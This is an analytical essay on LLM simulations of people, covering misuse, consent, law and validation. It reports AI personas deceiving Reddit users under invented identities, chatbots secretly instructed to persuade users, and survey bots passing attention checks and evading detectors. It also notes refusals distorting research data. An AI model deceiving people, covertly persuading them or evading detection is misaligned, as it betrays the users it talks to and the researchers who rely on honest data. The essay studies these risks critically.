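A hybrid simulation limits what the language model controls. Ordinary code stores each agent's opinion as a number and each friendship as an entry in a table, and updates both by rules the researcher wrote. The language model might write what an agent says to a friend or judge how strong an argument is, but it can't change an opinion or end a friendship by itself.

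In the drift model, this lets the researcher choose $\lambda$ instead of leaving it to the backbone model, and base it on experiments in which real people discuss an issue. The push $b$ also becomes easier to find. If the code moves opinions according to the language model's rating of each argument, and the model rates arguments for one side too highly, the bias remains, but the ratings are now in a file. The researcher can compare them with human ratings, correct them, or rerun the simulation with equal ratings for both sides to see how much the result depends on them.

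Most of the hybrid designs that Taillandier and colleagues describe control the agents' physical surroundings, not their opinions. In a simulation of city traffic, agents write daily travel plans, and a road network limits which plans they can carry out. In Concordia, a more general framework, an agent proposes an action in words, and a separate component checks whether the action is possible and works out its consequences. Such checks catch errors that aren't visible in the text alone. In one test environment, for example, agents claimed to own resources they didn't have.

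Hybrids give up some of what made language models attractive, because written rules restrict agents to changes the researcher thought of. This was the main weakness of the older agent-based models. If the rules determine nearly all of the agents' behavior, the language model may add only dialogue, and a simulation without it would be cheaper to run and easier to test.

Explicit rules also don't make the behaviour left to the language model realistic. Taillandier and colleagues use the term *physics washing* for the risk that a rigorous environment lends credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has properly tested. For example, a simulated evacuation can have every road and bridge in the right place and still rely on a language model to decide how many residents ignore the warning.

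## What counts as misuse of simulated people

A simulated evacuation that underestimates how many residents will ignore the warning can lead to deaths even if everyone involved meant well. An accurate simulation could also lead to deaths if someone used it to plan an attack. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, treat honest error and misuse as separate problems because preventing one doesn't prevent the other.

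We can tell error from misuse by asking whether the harm would disappear if the simulation were perfectly accurate. The harm from the bad evacuation plan would disappear, so that was an error, whereas the attack is misuse because greater accuracy would only make it more effective. A city that relies on an unchecked simulation is careless and may deserve blame, but this is still an error, since a better simulation would have prevented the harm.

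Misuse of simulated people takes four main forms: using an accurate model against the people it models, passing simulated people off as real, simulating an identifiable person against their will, and commissioning a simulation to justify a decision already made. Only passing simulated people off as real has clear documented cases. For the other three, the evidence is limited to cases that come close and to argument.

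### Using a model against the people in it

Luo and colleagues describe a simulation of the crowd at a large event. Planners could use it to find weak points in the evacuation procedure, and an attacker could use it to cause as much disruption and harm as possible. Their other scenario is a model of a country's immigrants. One government might use it to test how support policies would affect employment, schooling, housing and access to health care. Another might use it to find the enforcement strategy that drives out the most people, or cite its forecasts to justify harsher border controls.

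Both governments could use the same finding. Suppose the model correctly predicts that families stop visiting a clinic after a nearby immigration raid. A health department would have reason to arrange home visits, while a government that wanted the families to leave might count the empty clinic as a success.

These scenarios are hypothetical. The nearest documented case is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the team posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 without disclosing it. Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* describes a separate bot that scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies. The Decoder counts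 1,783 comments and reports that the personalised version had the highest success rate, 18%.

A profile is a model of an individual, and the researchers used it to persuade that individual. It is less than a simulated person because nobody can test a draft reply on it. The 18% is weak evidence of how well this works in general, because the forum's users had asked for counterarguments. The university also told 404 Media that the results would not be published, according to *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

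### Passing simulated people off as real

The Reddit experiment more clearly deceived readers about who was speaking. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the invented identities. Readers who gave weight to the survivor's experience were responding to something that had never happened. The researchers reviewed each comment for harmful content before posting it, but checking the wording could not fix this. Reddit's top lawyer called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment". The university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

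People can also deceive researchers by sending simulated respondents into surveys meant for humans. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions survey firms use to catch careless people and simple bots. A short instruction to favour the Republicans raised the share of cases in which it chose their 2028 candidate from 38.3% to 97.3%, but hardly changed which party it claimed to belong to.

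A few such respondents can change the result of a close poll. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is only 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. An actual attacker would need accounts on a survey panel and invitations to the right poll, and Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by address are probably immune.

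Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected in a panel whose operator tracks each account's history and devices. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it, so they are not neutral. But the distinction is sound, and Westwood tested only the easier task.

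Estimates of how often AI agents take real surveys vary widely. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), a Prolific-funded study found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't let them examine its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), whose materials are public, reports higher figures. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one of five AI tests, compared with 41.0% on Mechanical Turk and 2.4% of people who took the survey in person.

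Some of the online failures may come from real people who paste in answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Someone who gets help from a chatbot isn't a simulated person, though the researcher may learn as little from their answer as from a simulated person's.

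Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance. It escaped detection, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. That loss should deter people who fake surveys for money, but it is less likely to deter someone who wants to influence a poll and doesn't need to make a profit, since 52 responses would cost about $324.

In other cases, an organization publishes a simulation as a poll. *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), from the nonprofit policy group Heartland Forward, reports that 88% of "Americans" consider maternal mortality a serious problem in the United States, and that nearly 60% of "respondents" have had complications in pregnancy or childbirth or are close to someone who has. The respondents were agents simulated by the company Aaru, so none of them had been pregnant or known anyone who had. The document explains the simulation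 only at the end, where it also claims that the method is not subject to bias.

Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) used these results to report that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, and later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. Twelve days after that story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated the 88% as a share of Americans. 50+1, a site that collects polls and has decided to exclude synthetic ones, remarked that the first story looked like any other poll release. Heartland Forward disclosed the method, and nothing shows that it meant to deceive anyone. But a reader who saw only the headline figure would reasonably have assumed that people had answered the questions. That assumption would have been wrong even if the true figure were exactly 88%.

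A partly simulated poll may be harder to recognise than a fully simulated one. According to Silver Bulletin, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so the agents made up almost a quarter of the sample.

A poll can be faked without simulated people. In August 2026, a previously unknown company called Median Strategies admitted that it had made up its polls, as AP reported in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*. One showed Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). A poll of simulated people can be harder to dismiss than an invented one, because a real procedure produced its numbers.

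### Simulating a particular person against their will

The documented cases of this kind are imitations of people's voices and faces. Axios mentions robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. It also describes a fraud against the consultancy Arup, in which fake versions of company executives appeared on a video call with an employee and the firm lost over $25 million.

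These imitations attribute words to people who never said them. A digital twin could also predict what a person would say, so someone could rehearse a scam or threat on the twin before trying it on that person. There seems to be no documented case of this.

Building a twin of someone would not necessarily require their cooperation. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, had three small models predict a user's next reply from up to 29 earlier replies, using posts and comments collected online. Accuracy was low, and it was worse in German and Luxembourgish than in English. Some of the successes also reveal little about the individual. When someone posted that their father had died, one model wrote "So sorry for your loss", which was almost exactly what the real user had written, but many other people would have written the same. Twins built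 from long interviews are more accurate, but people have to agree to be interviewed.

Simulating someone who objects to being simulated isn't always misuse. Candidates have long practised for debates against a colleague who plays their opponent, and using a program built from the opponent's public speeches seems no worse. It would be worse if the program's owner fed it the opponent's private messages, or questioned it about an illness the opponent had kept secret.

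### Commissioning a simulation to justify a decision

Suppose a minister has already decided to close a hospital. The ministry commissions a simulation of local residents and publishes the result only if the simulated residents approve. Luo and colleagues argue that simulations can appeal to politicians partly because they spread responsibility. The political choice starts to look like a technical finding, and the developer, the ministry and the minister can each blame the others.

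This is easier with simulations than with polls because simulations are cheaper. Shor and colleagues found that reordering the facts in a prompt moved estimates of public support with a standard deviation of up to four points. If the results follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 attempts averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A ministry whose simulation averages 48% approval could therefore try 20 orderings and expect the best one to show about 55%. Twenty real polls would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Luo and colleagues want someone other than the commissioning party to control validation, but an independent checker would still miss this selection if the ministry handed over only its preferred run.

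There is no clear documented case of this kind of misuse. The maternal health poll comes closest, since Heartland Forward (2026) released it with its own plan for reducing maternal deaths and announced "A Clear National Mandate". But advocacy groups often publish favourable polls of real people, and nothing suggests that Heartland Forward would have hidden an unfavourable result. Such misuse is hard to prove because it requires knowing what the commissioner would have done with a different result.

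### Manufactured consensus

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider what could happen if someone did on a large scale what the Zurich team did with dozens of accounts. They define a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The personas adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tend to repeat the same messages at the same times, which helps platforms find them.

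The main danger is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which makes sense if those others reached it independently. But readers may mistake a thousand personas run by one operator for a thousand independent opinions. Schroeder and colleagues also warn of coordinated harassment and of fake text entering the training data of language models. They suspect that a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" already publishes mainly for the programs that collect such data. If so, the network could also distort the opinions of simulated voters.

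Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. They also cite a precedent that suggests caution, Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would remove some of the limits on human operators, but that doesn't guarantee that people will see the content.

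The table lists their main countermeasures along with weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge.

| Countermeasure | Intended effect | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for coordinated activity | Platforms find groups of accounts that are unlikely to be independent | Operators imitate real grassroots campaigns, which can look coordinated themselves |
| Optional "AI shields" | Users can label, hide or down-rank posts that probably come from a swarm | Swarms file false reports against their opponents |
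| Proof that a human owns an account | Personas become more expensive to create | Many people lack identification, attackers hijack verified accounts, and dissidents need anonymity |
| Openly labelled defensive agents | Accurate information reaches communities that a swarm has targeted | A government uses the agents to suppress dissent |
| No revenue or promotion for fake engagement | Manipulation becomes less profitable | Operators with political aims don't need the revenue |
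| An international "AI Influence Observatory" | Researchers and civil groups share evidence and publish verified reports | It can't enforce anything itself |

They also propose defensive simulation, in which researchers would release simulated swarms into an artificial copy of a social network and use the records to improve detectors before a real attack. The simulated attackers could be quite realistic, since the real ones would also be LLM agents. The simulated public is less reliable, because in the naming game the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on the model. These simulations should therefore be better for testing whether a detector can identify a swarm than for estimating how many people the swarm would persuade. An attacker with access to the same simulation could use it to practise avoiding the detectors.

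### How much covert persuasion achieves

Two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how dangerous AI persuasion is. They show what a manipulator might gain by reaching real people, though neither used simulated ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters arguing for British policy positions shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write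 54 words. When AI was limited to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general chatbot assistant to use for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on this measure may be zero. Among other participants, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points when the researchers asked immediately afterwards.

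The effects differ partly because the subject seldom came up. Only a third of the targeted users had encountered it after five weeks, and the share reached only 60% even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. On their full scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If it came entirely from the users who encountered the subject, the effect on them was $0.034/0.60 \approx 0.057$, less than a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the gap. A passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a whole conversation.

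Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. This is convincing for an assistant that has to wait for its subject to come up, but less so for forum personas, whose operator can choose a thread where people are already arguing about it, as the Zurich team did. A swarm of personas would still have to attract readers, and the Russian operation mostly reached a small share of users.

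### Why inaccurate simulations can still help a manipulator

Simulated people are often wrong, but they can still help a manipulator. A campaign choosing between two messages only needs to know which one works better, and a simulation can get that right even when it greatly overstates the effects of both.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predicted and real effects of a set of messages. If both follow a bell curve, the chance of picking the better of two randomly chosen messages is

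$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If simulated and real effects have a correlation of 0.85, as Hewitt and colleagues found across 70 survey experiments, a simulation would pick the more effective of two advertisements 82% of the time. That falls to 67% with a correlation of 0.5 and 56% with 0.2. A correlation of 0.85 is probably too high for two versions of the same advertisement, because their effects would be closer together than those of 70 different experiments.

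The simulation can also rank messages wrongly if its errors favour a certain kind of message. If simulated voters are more rational than real ones, they may prefer a careful argument to a frightening slogan that would work better on real voters. A campaign that noticed this could use the simulation to narrow fifty messages to five and then test those on real people.

Manipulators can also tolerate more mistakes than honest planners. A campaign that picks the wrong advertisement loses some money, while a city that picks the wrong evacuation route may lose lives. Some kinds of misuse don't need accuracy at all. A minister looking for support for a policy would rather have a simulation that favors it than a correct one, and the Zurich team's invented survivor only had to be believable.

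### The accuracy dilemma

Improving simulations creates a dilemma for researchers. Better simulations are safer for planners to rely on because they reduce the harm from honest error, but they can also be more useful to people who want to exploit the results.

Keeping simulations inaccurate would be a poor way to prevent their misuse for persuasion, because it would hurt manipulators less than honest users who need reliable numbers. A city planning for an evacuation needs to know whether 5% or 30% of residents will ignore the order, while a campaign choosing between advertisements may already get much of what it wants from a rough ranking.

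The dilemma is harder to escape in Luo and colleagues' scenarios. An attacker would benefit from knowing how a crowd really moves, and a government planning deportations from knowing how families really respond. Improvements that help the evacuation planners and the health department could also help the attacker and the government. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference between good and bad uses to the power institutions have over the people they simulate. Accuracy doesn't change that power, so protection has to come from rules about who may run the simulation and for what purpose.

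## Consent and control over access to simulated people

Whoever holds a simulation can decide who may question it and what they may ask. The best-documented plan for controlling access covers Park and colleagues' simulations of 1,052 Americans. Each interview-based agent's prompt contains the person's interview transcript, so a user who could ask anything might get the agent to repeat private details.

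### Two levels of access

Under the plan published with the 2024 version of the study, the transcripts stay at Stanford University. Users send questions to a server, which runs the agents and returns answers. Park and colleagues considered limits on which questions users ask, whether users see individual answers, and who may use the system. They settled on two levels of access.

*Open access* is limited to academic researchers who sign a usage agreement. They pick a fixed task, such as a survey from the original study, and a group of agents, such as women in the Midwest. The server returns only combined results for that group. Researchers can suggest new questions, which the team reviews before adding.

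*Restricted access* lets a researcher ask any question and see each agent's answer. To get it, the researcher must explain the project's purpose and how it could harm the participants, and the team must approve the request.

The participants consented to academic use only. They can withdraw, and the team promised to honour withdrawals for 25 years. In the November 2026 version of the study, Park and colleagues say they have not publicly released the interviews or the agents built from them, and that nobody will use either commercially. Academic researchers can request the participants' survey answers with identifying details removed.

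It is unclear whether participants have ever been able to check how anyone used their agents, because accounts of the logging differ. The 2024 plan includes an audit log that lets the team monitor how researchers use the agents and tighten access if necessary. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) reported that the team had established a log for every agent that let participants see what their agents were doing. Four months later, the researchers' own policy brief for Stanford HAI described such a log only as a possibility they had proposed.

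### What an approved user could still do

Fixed questions stop a user from interrogating an agent about its subject's life or trying out a scam on it. Combined results only partly hide individual answers. Suppose 60% of a group of 50 agents say yes to a sensitive question. The user then excludes people over 75, which removes one agent, and the result becomes 59.2% of 49. The count fell from 30 to 29, so the excluded agent said yes. A server can block this by refusing to report on groups that are very small or nearly identical to each other, but the published plan includes no such rule.

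Restricted access carries more risk. Park and colleagues acknowledge that probing questions could identify a participant even if the user never sees the transcript. The United States has about 270 million adults, and

$$\log_2(270{,}000{,}000) \approx 28,$$

so 28 yes-or-no facts would single out one of them if each fact halved the number of people who still fit. Real facts overlap and agents make mistakes, so in practice it would take more. But a home town or an unusual job narrows the search much further than a yes or no does.

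An approved user could also save thousands of an agent's answers and use them to build a copy elsewhere. If the participant later withdrew, Stanford could delete the original but not the copy. The usage agreement can forbid copying, and Stanford might notice an unusual number of questions in the log.

Neither would help much if the questions were legitimate. Researchers studying why people fall for fraudulent messages need to find out which messages work, and someone could then use the most effective ones on real people. The reviewers know only what the applicant tells them. Park and colleagues also considered requiring approval from the applicant's own ethics board, but noted that this would slow adoption in fields such as machine learning, where such approval is unusual. Their final plan doesn't include it.

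### Control by the person represented

Joon Sung Park, who led the study, argues more broadly that a simulated person, like genomic data, should belong to and be controlled by the person it represents. In the Stanford HAI article from January 2025, he compares a simulated person to a self-portrait and says people should be able to remove their agent "from all contexts where it is functioning".

Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, defend a similar position and want the law to recognise people as the owners of their twins. They rely partly on the widely shared intuition that personal data belong to the person they describe. They would keep such data private by default and let people move their twins between services.

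People who own their digital twins can lose control of them by selling them. Someone who needs money might sell a twin outright for $60 and then have no say when the buyer uses it to test loan advertisements. A right to withdraw that nobody can sign away would protect that person better than a property right.

Like a genome, an interview reveals something about the person's relatives. The script that Park and colleagues used includes questions about arrests of participants, their family members and their friends. A participant can't consent on behalf of those family members and friends.

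The principle is harder to apply to twins that don't begin with a willing participant. StatSocial (2026), a marketing data company, advertises digital twins that draw on data about "more than 100 million U.S. adults". This figure is the company's own, and its other pages give over 150 million and over 219 million. Each twin is based on the observed behaviour of one individual, according to the company's *The proof behind the panel* (2026). The company also connects public profiles with household and offline data, according to its *Digital Twins grounded in real behavior*.

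Park's principle implies that each of these people should be able to refuse, but most of them probably don't know that StatSocial has a twin of them. StatSocial describes its twins as anonymized, which may protect people from its customers but also makes it harder for people to control their twins. To withdraw a twin, a person has to find out which one is theirs. StatSocial can delete the right twin only if it can tell whose it is, and in that case the twin is anonymous only to the customers.

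A dead person can't withdraw consent. Jurcys and colleagues mention DigiDan, a language model trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024. Dennett had agreed to the project, but many people will die without considering the question. Heirs could decide for them, though an heir may have a stake in the answers. For example, a son who asks his late mother's digital twin who should get the house shouldn't also control its prompt. A reasonable default would be to stop using a twin when its subject dies, unless the subject left other instructions.

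Individual control works least well for a composite of many people. RTI, an American research institute, offers a synthetic population with records for 303 million individuals. The records, which RTI calls "highly extensible digital twins", are statistical constructions that aren't meant to match particular people, so nobody could claim one as their own. When a composite does draw on known individuals, one person's withdrawal has little effect. If one person leaves a group of 1,000, the share answering yes to a question changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. A government could still use the composite to plan deportations and use the findings against people who had withdrawn or never taken part.

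A twin may also be wrong about its subject. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object that researchers adopted the "digital twin" metaphor for language models of individuals without analysing it rigorously. The word "twin" does suggest a closeness that the evidence often doesn't support. The case for control is just as strong when a twin is inaccurate, because its errors can harm the person it simulates. For example, an employer might reject an applicant because her twin's answers falsely suggested that she had stolen. A right to correct the twin would help only partly, because she would have to give its owner more information about herself, so she might do better to have it deleted.

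### Twins built by someone else

The main weakness of an access system is that it applies only to the agents behind it. Park and colleagues have published the code for their interviewer and agents so that other researchers can build simulations from their own data. Anyone with suitable data can also use an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own computer. In the study's tests, one such model did nearly as well as the commercial one, even without extra training.

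The main obstacle is therefore data, which many organisations already have. One public dataset contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), Park's company, Simile, built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and has since added input from a few million more through Gallup and other partners. The interviews were presumably not the Stanford ones, given the ban on commercial use. CVS Health, a pharmacy chain, has used data from 400,000 of Simile's twins to study why patients don't take their medicine. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) reports that Simile's stated goal is to model all eight billion people. A good test of Park's proposal will be whether the people Simile models can see how clients use their twins, and withdraw them.

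The Stanford system still protects 1,052 people who disclosed a great deal about themselves. StatSocial's data probably reveal much less about most individuals than a long interview would, and its advertised accuracy figures are for overall results, such as the national vote, not individual answers. But a company that has never signed Stanford's agreement is not bound by it, so any protection against that company has to come from the law.

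### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the person being simulated. Mondaq's *The Input and the Outcome* explains that the regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Building a twin of an identifiable person to predict their opinions seems to fit this definition. The builder needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights don't override. The twin's guesses may also count as personal data, even when they are wrong, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data.

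Public posts are not exempt from data protection law. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for illegally collecting photos of faces for its facial recognition service. The case involved biometric data, which has stronger protection than most text, so it is only a rough guide to how regulators would treat a twin built from someone's posts.

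The GDPR also limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that automatically refused a loan because the applicant's twin predicted a default would probably fall under this rule. A shampoo company that surveyed 10,000 twins would not, because it wouldn't be making a decision about any of the people they represent. The regulation doesn't cover the dead, or data that nobody can reasonably link to a person. It also has little bearing on StatSocial's twins of adults in the United States.

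Builders may soon find it easier to rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, assesses a proposed amendment that would confirm legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI models. CERRE considers this a gain because it would remove legal uncertainty. The amendment would also weaken Park's principle, since a company could train a model on people's data without first asking them.

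The EU's AI Act mainly protects the people who see a system's output. Since 2 August 2026, its transparency duties have applied to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. The duties can also bind providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The last column of the table is an interpretation, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

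| Duty | Who has it | Likely effect on simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | Covers a twin that chats with the public. An analyst who questions a synthetic sample already knows. |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | Seems to cover written answers. Untested for percentages calculated from them. |
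| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Covers a twin with a realistic copy of someone's face or voice, but not one that only writes. |
| Label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Untested for a report that a person writes about simulated respondents. |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems won't apply until 2 December 2027, after a delay described in Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

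The AI Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*, so the term doesn't cover text. The separate duty to label text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore publish an edited, AI-written article about a synthetic poll without labelling the article, and this duty doesn't clearly require it to mention that the respondents were simulated.

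None of the four duties requires anyone to tell people that a company has built a text-only twin of them. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and this exemption probably covers many university simulations.

### What American law requires

Most of the relevant rules in the United States are state laws. California's privacy act comes closest to covering digital twins, because it counts inferences used to profile a person's preferences or attitudes as personal information. But it exempts data that a company can't reasonably link to an individual, so whether it covers a twin depends largely on how anonymous the twin is.

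Starting in August 2026, California's Delete Act requires data brokers to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. A data broker is a business that sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with. A company might argue that it sells only a twin's answers, not information about the person behind it. No court seems to have ruled on that argument.

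Virginia and several other states let people opt out of profiling, but only when it supports decisions with significant effects, such as hiring or lending. The opt-out would rarely cover ordinary market research.

Likeness laws protect people from the unauthorised commercial use of their identity. California's statute lists name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, and a 2024 law in Tennessee covers imitations of a person's voice. A company that sold a talking copy of a singer without permission would clearly risk breaking such laws. An unnamed twin among 10,000 survey respondents uses none of these features, so the statutes probably don't apply, even if it reproduces the person's opinions well. It is less clear whether they cover a text-only chatbot sold under a real person's name. A 2024 report by the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas,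 but it defined these replicas only as images, video and audio.

### Providers' rules and refusals

Companies that run language models can add their own restrictions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They also prohibit political campaigning, and read literally, that ban would rule out testing a candidate's messages on synthetic voters. If a provider discovers a violation, it can close the customer's account.

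The provider usually sees only the prompt, however. A prompt that contains a life story and asks how the person would respond to an urgent request for money could come from a bank training customers to recognise fraud, or from a fraudster. Both may use the same wording, and the prompt doesn't show whether the person agreed to be simulated. Users of open-weight models don't need an account, and they can retrain a model to remove many of its refusals.

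Model refusals are no more reliable as a safeguard. In the EXAM simulations, no guardrail stopped the models from playing extremists who tried to recruit others. Refusals may also distort the results of legitimate studies. Suppose an accurate simulation would have 30 of 100 landlords turn down a tenant with a foreign-sounding name, but the model refuses to answer for 20 of those 30. If the researcher excludes the refusals, 10 of the remaining 80 landlords discriminate, and the estimated rate of discrimination falls from 30% to 12.5%.

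A researcher can count refusals and see which questions and groups they affect. If the model instead portrays a prejudiced landlord as polite and accepting, the problem is worse because the answer looks complete. Providers could offer vetted researchers a version that refuses less often, but they would then have to judge applicants' purposes, as the Stanford reviewers do.

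## Standards for validating, reporting and relying on simulations

An honest researcher with approved access can still draw a false conclusion from a simulation, and a government may act on it. Some safeguards therefore govern what people may conclude from simulated people, how they should present the results, and which decisions they may base on them. Most of these safeguards depend on *validation*, checking a simulation's output against evidence about real people that was not used to build the simulation.

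### Why validation is the central difficulty

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the validation problem to older agent-based models, whose hand-written rules often had little evidence behind them. A model with enough adjustable assumptions can reproduce almost any pattern, and even a good match doesn't show what caused the pattern. For example, Thomas Schelling's influential 1971 model shows that segregated neighbourhoods can arise because residents prefer to live near people like themselves. A city could also become segregated because banks refuse to lend in some districts. Both processes could produce the same map, so officials couldn't tell from the map whether they should regulate the banks.

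Language models make simulated agents more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that the models may make simulations even harder to validate. The models' responses vary from run to run, are hard to explain, and may reflect stereotypes or memorized research. Simulations of untried policies are harder still to validate, because those policies differ from the models' training data.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which simulated people interact, and found that researchers often judged the simulations by how plausible the output looked. One early project built an imitation of Reddit and tested whether people could tell its conversations from real ones. A simulation can pass this test even if real users hold quite different opinions, or hold the same ones in different proportions.

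The review's minimum standard has three parts. Researchers should test the outcome or mechanism the simulation is meant to inform, compare it with evidence from real people, and report results from several runs, if possible with checks on the most important settings. Suppose a city simulates how homeowners would respond to a rule that lets them add a flat to their property. Checking only whether the simulated owners liked the mayor as much as real owners do would fail the first part, however close the match. Comparing the results with building applications in a similar city that already has the rule would be much more relevant. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes a similar demand in its title.

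The minimum standard doesn't specify how close the match has to be, and no single figure would suit every use. An error of six points hardly matters if the city only wants to drop the least popular of four plans and that plan trails the others by 25 points. The same error makes a simulation useless for predicting a referendum that is likely to end 51 to 49.

### Questions that need more variety than the agents have

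In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) focus on the lack of variety among simulated people, who tend to behave like an "average persona". To test whether this matters, they imagine replacing every agent with the population average. If the research question could still be answered, a simulation may be suitable.

A variation on a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Wu and colleagues cite, illustrates the test. Suppose 100 homeowners live on a street, and each will add a flat once a certain number of neighbours have done so. One owner builds regardless, another waits for one neighbour, another for two, and so on up to 99. Each new flat prompts the next until all 100 owners have built. Now suppose the owner who was waiting for one neighbour waits for two instead. The first owner builds, and nobody follows. The average number of neighbours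 that owners wait for rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of new flats falls from 100 to one. If every owner waited for the average number, nobody would build.

A simulation with accurate averages but too little variety therefore can't predict such a tipping point. Wu and colleagues think current simulations may also be unsuitable for studying inequality, polarisation, the influence of minorities, outcomes that depend on who acts first, and the behaviour of particular subgroups. Current simulations are better suited to studying whether a market can reach a stable state, which way average opinion will move, and how a network's structure affects the result.

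Claims should also match the evidence. If the average is right but the answers vary too little, Wu and colleagues accept claims about broad patterns in the group but advise caution about exact percentages and about interpreting one agent's decisions. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may reveal very little about real people.

In a review of 21 studies from 2023 to 2025, 14 compared the simulation with some evidence about people. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variation, and seven of those nine found less variation than among people. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depended heavily on variation, but only four of these checked both averages and variation. However, 18 of the 21 kept their conclusions modest, claiming only broad patterns.

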